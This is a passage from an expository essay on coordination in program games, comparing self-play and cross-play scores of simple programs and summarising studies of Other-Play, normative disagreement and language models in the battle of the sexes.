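Player 1 submits the program in the row and player 2 the one in the column:

| | Always A | Always B | Follower | Coin | Reversed coin | Renegotiating coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 |
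| **Always B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 |
| **Follower** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Coin** | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Reversed coin** | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 0 |
| **Renegotiating coin** | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

A coin program matches a constant program half the time, so when "always A" plays against a coin program, player 1 earns 1 on average and player 2 earns 0.5. The follower reads the same public number as its partner, so it matches every coin program, whereas the coin and the reversed coin never match each other.

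On the diagonal, where each program meets its copy, the players always match and earn 1.5 each on average. Off the diagonal they match 60% of the time and earn 0.9. Player 1's averages are:

| Player 1's program | Self-play | Cross-play against the other five |
|---|---|---|
| **Always A** | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| **Always B** | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **Follower** | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| **Coin** | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| **Reversed coin** | 1.5 | 0.6 |
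| **Renegotiating coin** | 1.5 | 0.9 |

Self-play puts the follower joint last and cross-play puts it first. (Player 2's cross-play averages are the same with "always A" and "always B" swapped.)

Looking for an equilibrium in the table doesn't help player 1 choose a program, because there are several. Duclaux and colleagues note that a program game with a finite list of programs always has an equilibrium if the players may randomise over programs. In this game, even the equilibria without randomising have different payoffs, including (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1.5, 1.5).

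### How the ranking depends on the opponents

The cross-play average gives every opponent the same weight, which is an arbitrary belief about what player 2 will submit. Here are player 1's expected payoffs against three other populations. In each, one kind of program makes up 70% of the opponents:

| Player 1's program | 70% always B, 20% coin, 10% follower | 70% follower, 20% coin, 10% always B | 70% coin, 20% follower, 10% always B |
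|---|---|---|---|
| **Always A** | 0.40 | **1.60** | 1.10 |
| **Always B** | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| **Follower** | **1.10** | 1.10 | 1.35 |
| **Coin** | 0.80 | 1.40 | **1.40** |
| **Reversed coin** | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.35 |
| **Renegotiating coin** | 0.80 | 1.40 | **1.40** |

The follower does best against opponents who insist, "always A" does best against followers, and the coin does best against other coins. Because a cross-play score depends on the pool of opponents, an author who reports a single score should also report the pool. If many authors choose followers because of their good average in the first table, player 2 does best to submit "always B". The follower then earns player 1 only 1, which lowers that average.

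The renegotiating coin earns exactly what the plain coin earns in every column, because no other program in the pool renegotiates and so it always plays its default. The benefit of the renegotiation format can't be measured in a pool where no other program uses it. If the reversed coin included the same published routine, the two would earn (1, 1) instead of (0, 0) when they met, and the renegotiating coin's cross-play average would rise from 0.9 to 1.1.

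### Diagnosing a poor score

If a program always coordinates with a copy of itself but often fails to coordinate with other programs, that suggests it relies on an arbitrary convention. The score for each pair is more informative than the average. Two programs that choose independently, and choose each option equally often, match about half the time. If a pair never matches, as with the two coins, the programs are probably following the same idea with one detail reversed, and changing that detail in either program would make them match.

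When the payoffs stay at the fall-back value, such as the 2/3 that each player gets from two punishing programs, the fault is probably in recognition. The program's author can confirm this by recording which branch ran. The same record would show that the renegotiating coin's special branch never ran in the table above.

The author can also relabel the game for one of the two programs and see whether the result changes. Suppose she swaps the names A and B for player 2's program, moves the payoffs with the names, and translates its choice back afterwards. A copy of the coin program then behaves like the reversed coin, and the pair earns nothing instead of (1.5, 1.5). If the partner is equally likely to use either labelling, each player expects half of 1.5, or 0.75, the same as if each program flipped its own private fair coin.

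The coin program passes this test if its author writes "player 1's favourite outcome" in place of A and "player 2's favourite outcome" in place of B, and has the program find them in the payoff table. It would still fail if the two programs disagreed about which of them was player 1, but in the standard program game they can't, so relying on player numbers is harmless there. A program that fails a relabelling test isn't necessarily bad, since a convention based on labels works well among authors who share the labels. The test should change only what the authors might see differently.

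### Trained agents that could not read each other

Researchers found the gap between self-play and cross-play on a larger scale in agents they trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. These agents could not read each other's code and could respond only to a partner's actions.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that train separately and must then coordinate the first time they meet. In its simplest game, two players each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they get a reward of 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train by self-play settle on one of the nine and get 1 with their training partner. That lever differs from the other eight only in its label, so two players who can't agree on labels and choose among the nine match only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever is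 the only one they can both pick out, so it is the best choice.

Their training method, Other-Play, turns the relabelling test into a goal. It looks for the pair of strategies π1 and π2 that maximises

average over φ of J(π1, φ(π2)),

where J is the expected score and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game's structure unchanged. A strategy that depends on an arbitrary label scores badly on average, because the relabelled partner usually breaks the tie differently.

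Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about colours and numbers. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so the experimenters relabelled them. They trained 12 agents with each method, varying the network design and the random seed, and had every pair play 10,000 games. In the table below, SAD is a leading self-play method, and the extra task trains an agent to predict which of its cards it can play or discard.

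| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| **SAD** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **SAD with Other-Play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **SAD with the extra task** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **SAD with both** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods have nearly the same self-play scores, so those scores alone give no reason to prefer any of them. Some of the agents' private codes explain the low score in the first row. For example, one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner from another training run took the hint to mean "play your second card".

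Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two agents, averaging 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a strong self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so testing it with such similar agents had greatly overstated how well it would do with unfamiliar partners. Hu and colleagues also tried training methods based on limited steps of reasoning and on populations of agents, but none gave high cross-play scores.

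Other-Play can still leave a tie between incompatible plans. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed this with a game of two levers and two rounds. Players get 1 each round if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice before the second round. In the first round they can only choose at random. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Both plans maximise the Other-Play objective. Each earns 0.5 on average, since the first round averages 0 and the second earns 1 half the time and averages 0 otherwise. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they fail in the second round whenever they matched in the first, and the average falls to −0.5.

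Treutlein and colleagues suspect that ties of this kind, and not only imperfect training, may explain the gap of about eight points between self-play and cross-play when Hu and colleagues added Other-Play alone to SAD. To break such ties, they train several strategies, score each in a way that doesn't depend on labels, and keep the highest-scoring one. The scores come from a neural network with random but fixed weights, which works much like a hash function. With up to 32 strategies to choose from, separately trained agents came close to the best possible cross-play result. Treutlein and colleagues also proved that the method is optimal when the players share an algorithm but no labels.

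Both players need the same scoring network, but letting them share one reintroduces an arbitrary convention. In response to the proof, they proposed changing the problem so that designers could share only high-level ideas, and no random seeds, parameters or code. They admitted that the distinction between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and left a precise definition to later work. The program game has a clearer rule, because the programmers write separately and the programs can read each other's full source code only afterwards.

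### Agents trained on different norms

In the lever game and Hanabi, both players get the same score. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied agents whose interests conflict, and who again cannot read each other's code. One of their games is a repeated battle of the sexes in which the two coordinated outcomes have payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2). An agent trained to maximise the total payoff prefers the first outcome, and one trained to avoid inequality prefers the second.

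In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents cooperated with each other as well as with their training partners. In the repeated battle of the sexes, they did slightly worse in cross-play when they had trained on the same norm, and much worse when they had trained on different ones. (Some training runs that should have maximised the total settled on the equal outcome instead, and the experimenters discarded them.)

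They also built a game in which two agents move around a grid collecting coins. It combines a conflict over norms with a temptation to cheat. A score of 1 means the best possible result by at least one of the norms, and 0 means a breakdown. An agent that maximised the total payoff scored 0.82 with a separately trained agent of the same kind. With an inequality-averse partner, it scored 0.12 in one of the two possible seatings but did well in the other. The agents could punish cheating, and some punished a partner because they mistook its different idea of fairness for cheating.

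An agent that accepts either norm can avoid many of these failures. It starts with one norm and picks again at random if its partner seems to be following the other. In the seating where the total-maximising agent had scored 0.12, it scored 0.69 with a flexible partner. In the repeated battle of the sexes, agents failed to coordinate only when they had no acceptable norm in common. But an agent that accepts both norms ends up with (2, 2) against one that insists on equality, so in the first seat it gets 2 when it might have got 4. The follower in the six-program table has the same weakness against "always B".

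Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off is hard to avoid. Suppose each player uses a strategy from the equilibrium they prefer. In cross-play, player 1 can't earn more than she gets in player 2's preferred equilibrium, because otherwise she would gain by deviating from it. The same holds for player 2 with the roles reversed. In the running game, two authors who each hold out for their favourite outcome therefore get at most 1 each, which is what renegotiation guarantees. An author can get more only with a program that isn't part of such an equilibrium, and opponents can exploit that program.

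### Language models choosing actions

Most experiments with language models in the battle of the sexes give the model a description of the game and the earlier rounds, but no code, and ask for an action. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play ten-round games against each other and against simple fixed strategies. The coordinated outcomes in their battle of the sexes had payoffs of (10, 7) and (7, 10).

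People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, so one of the fixed strategies alternated between the two options. GPT-4 chose its preferred option in every round against it, and so matched only half the time. It averaged 5 points a round, while taking turns would have earned 8.5. GPT-4 still matched in only half the rounds when the experimenters changed the letters, the order of the options, the units of payment and the cover story, which ruled out a quirk of the labels as the cause.

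GPT-4 could predict the pattern. When the experimenters asked it for the other player's next move, it answered correctly from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 if it was only watching the game. Asking it to predict before choosing improved its play. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), the preprint of the same study, reports that it then took turns from round 6. The prompt also improved its coordination with human players. A program that reads its partner's code can fail in the same way, by correctly predicting the partner's move and then not acting on the prediction.

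The models in that study are several years old, and some later ones did better. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of a repeated battle of the sexes, GPT-4o did so moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), results varied widely with the language of the prompt. Translation is a kind of relabelling, since it doesn't change the payoffs. Llama 4 agents often did slightly better in English and Arabic when they could not talk to each other first, especially in single-round games. However, the experimenters ran fewer trials of this game to save computing costs.

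*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* uses three fixed opponents in its coordination games: one always plays A, one always plays B, and one alternates. Others can repeat the test, and models are easy to compare because they all face the same behaviour. But the opponents never adapt, so the test can't show whether two adaptable players would both give way.

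### Language models reading and writing programs

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* gives models access to code in two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players on a grid can take coins that belong to the other player. These coins are unrelated to a shared random draw. Neither game is a coordination game, since the difficulty in both is the temptation to gain at the other player's expense rather than the choice between two good equilibria.

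Part of the study is still relevant because it tests whether models understand a strategy from its source code. The models read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the experimenters had removed comments and class names, and 84% when they had scrambled every name in the code. So models can often recognise a strategy even when the names in its code have changed, which text comparison can't do. They were less accurate on programs that use randomness, which would matter for coin programs.

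Agents in the study then submitted programs over ten rounds, and each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first round. Later programs relied more on what had happened in earlier rounds, which isn't possible when each agent submits only once. The agents were instructed to cooperate, to deceive or simply to maximise their payoff, but they all ran on Kimi-K2, so no program was tested against one written by a different model.

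A separate benchmark, MLGym, had language models write code for the battle of the sexes. According to *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, the opponents were simple programs that acted at random. In the running game, against an opponent that tosses a fair coin, player 1 would earn 1 on average from "always A" and 1/2 from "always B". The best program therefore always plays its own player's preferred action, and the test does not reward finding a convention that another author might share.

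*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of the other player's code. A strategy responds to the model's prediction of what that code will do, so it doesn't need matching source text or a formal proof. Such an interpreter might well detect that a partner reads the coin the opposite way. If both programs detect this and both reverse their own reading, they still mismatch.

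None of these experiments tested independently written programs that read each other in a coordination game. Such an experiment could be modelled on the six-program table. Several models would each write a program for the running game without seeing the others' work, and each program would then play every other in both seats, with and without relabelling. The models should come from different families, because in the focal-point tests models agreed more readily with others from their own family, so using a single family would bring the result closer to self-play.
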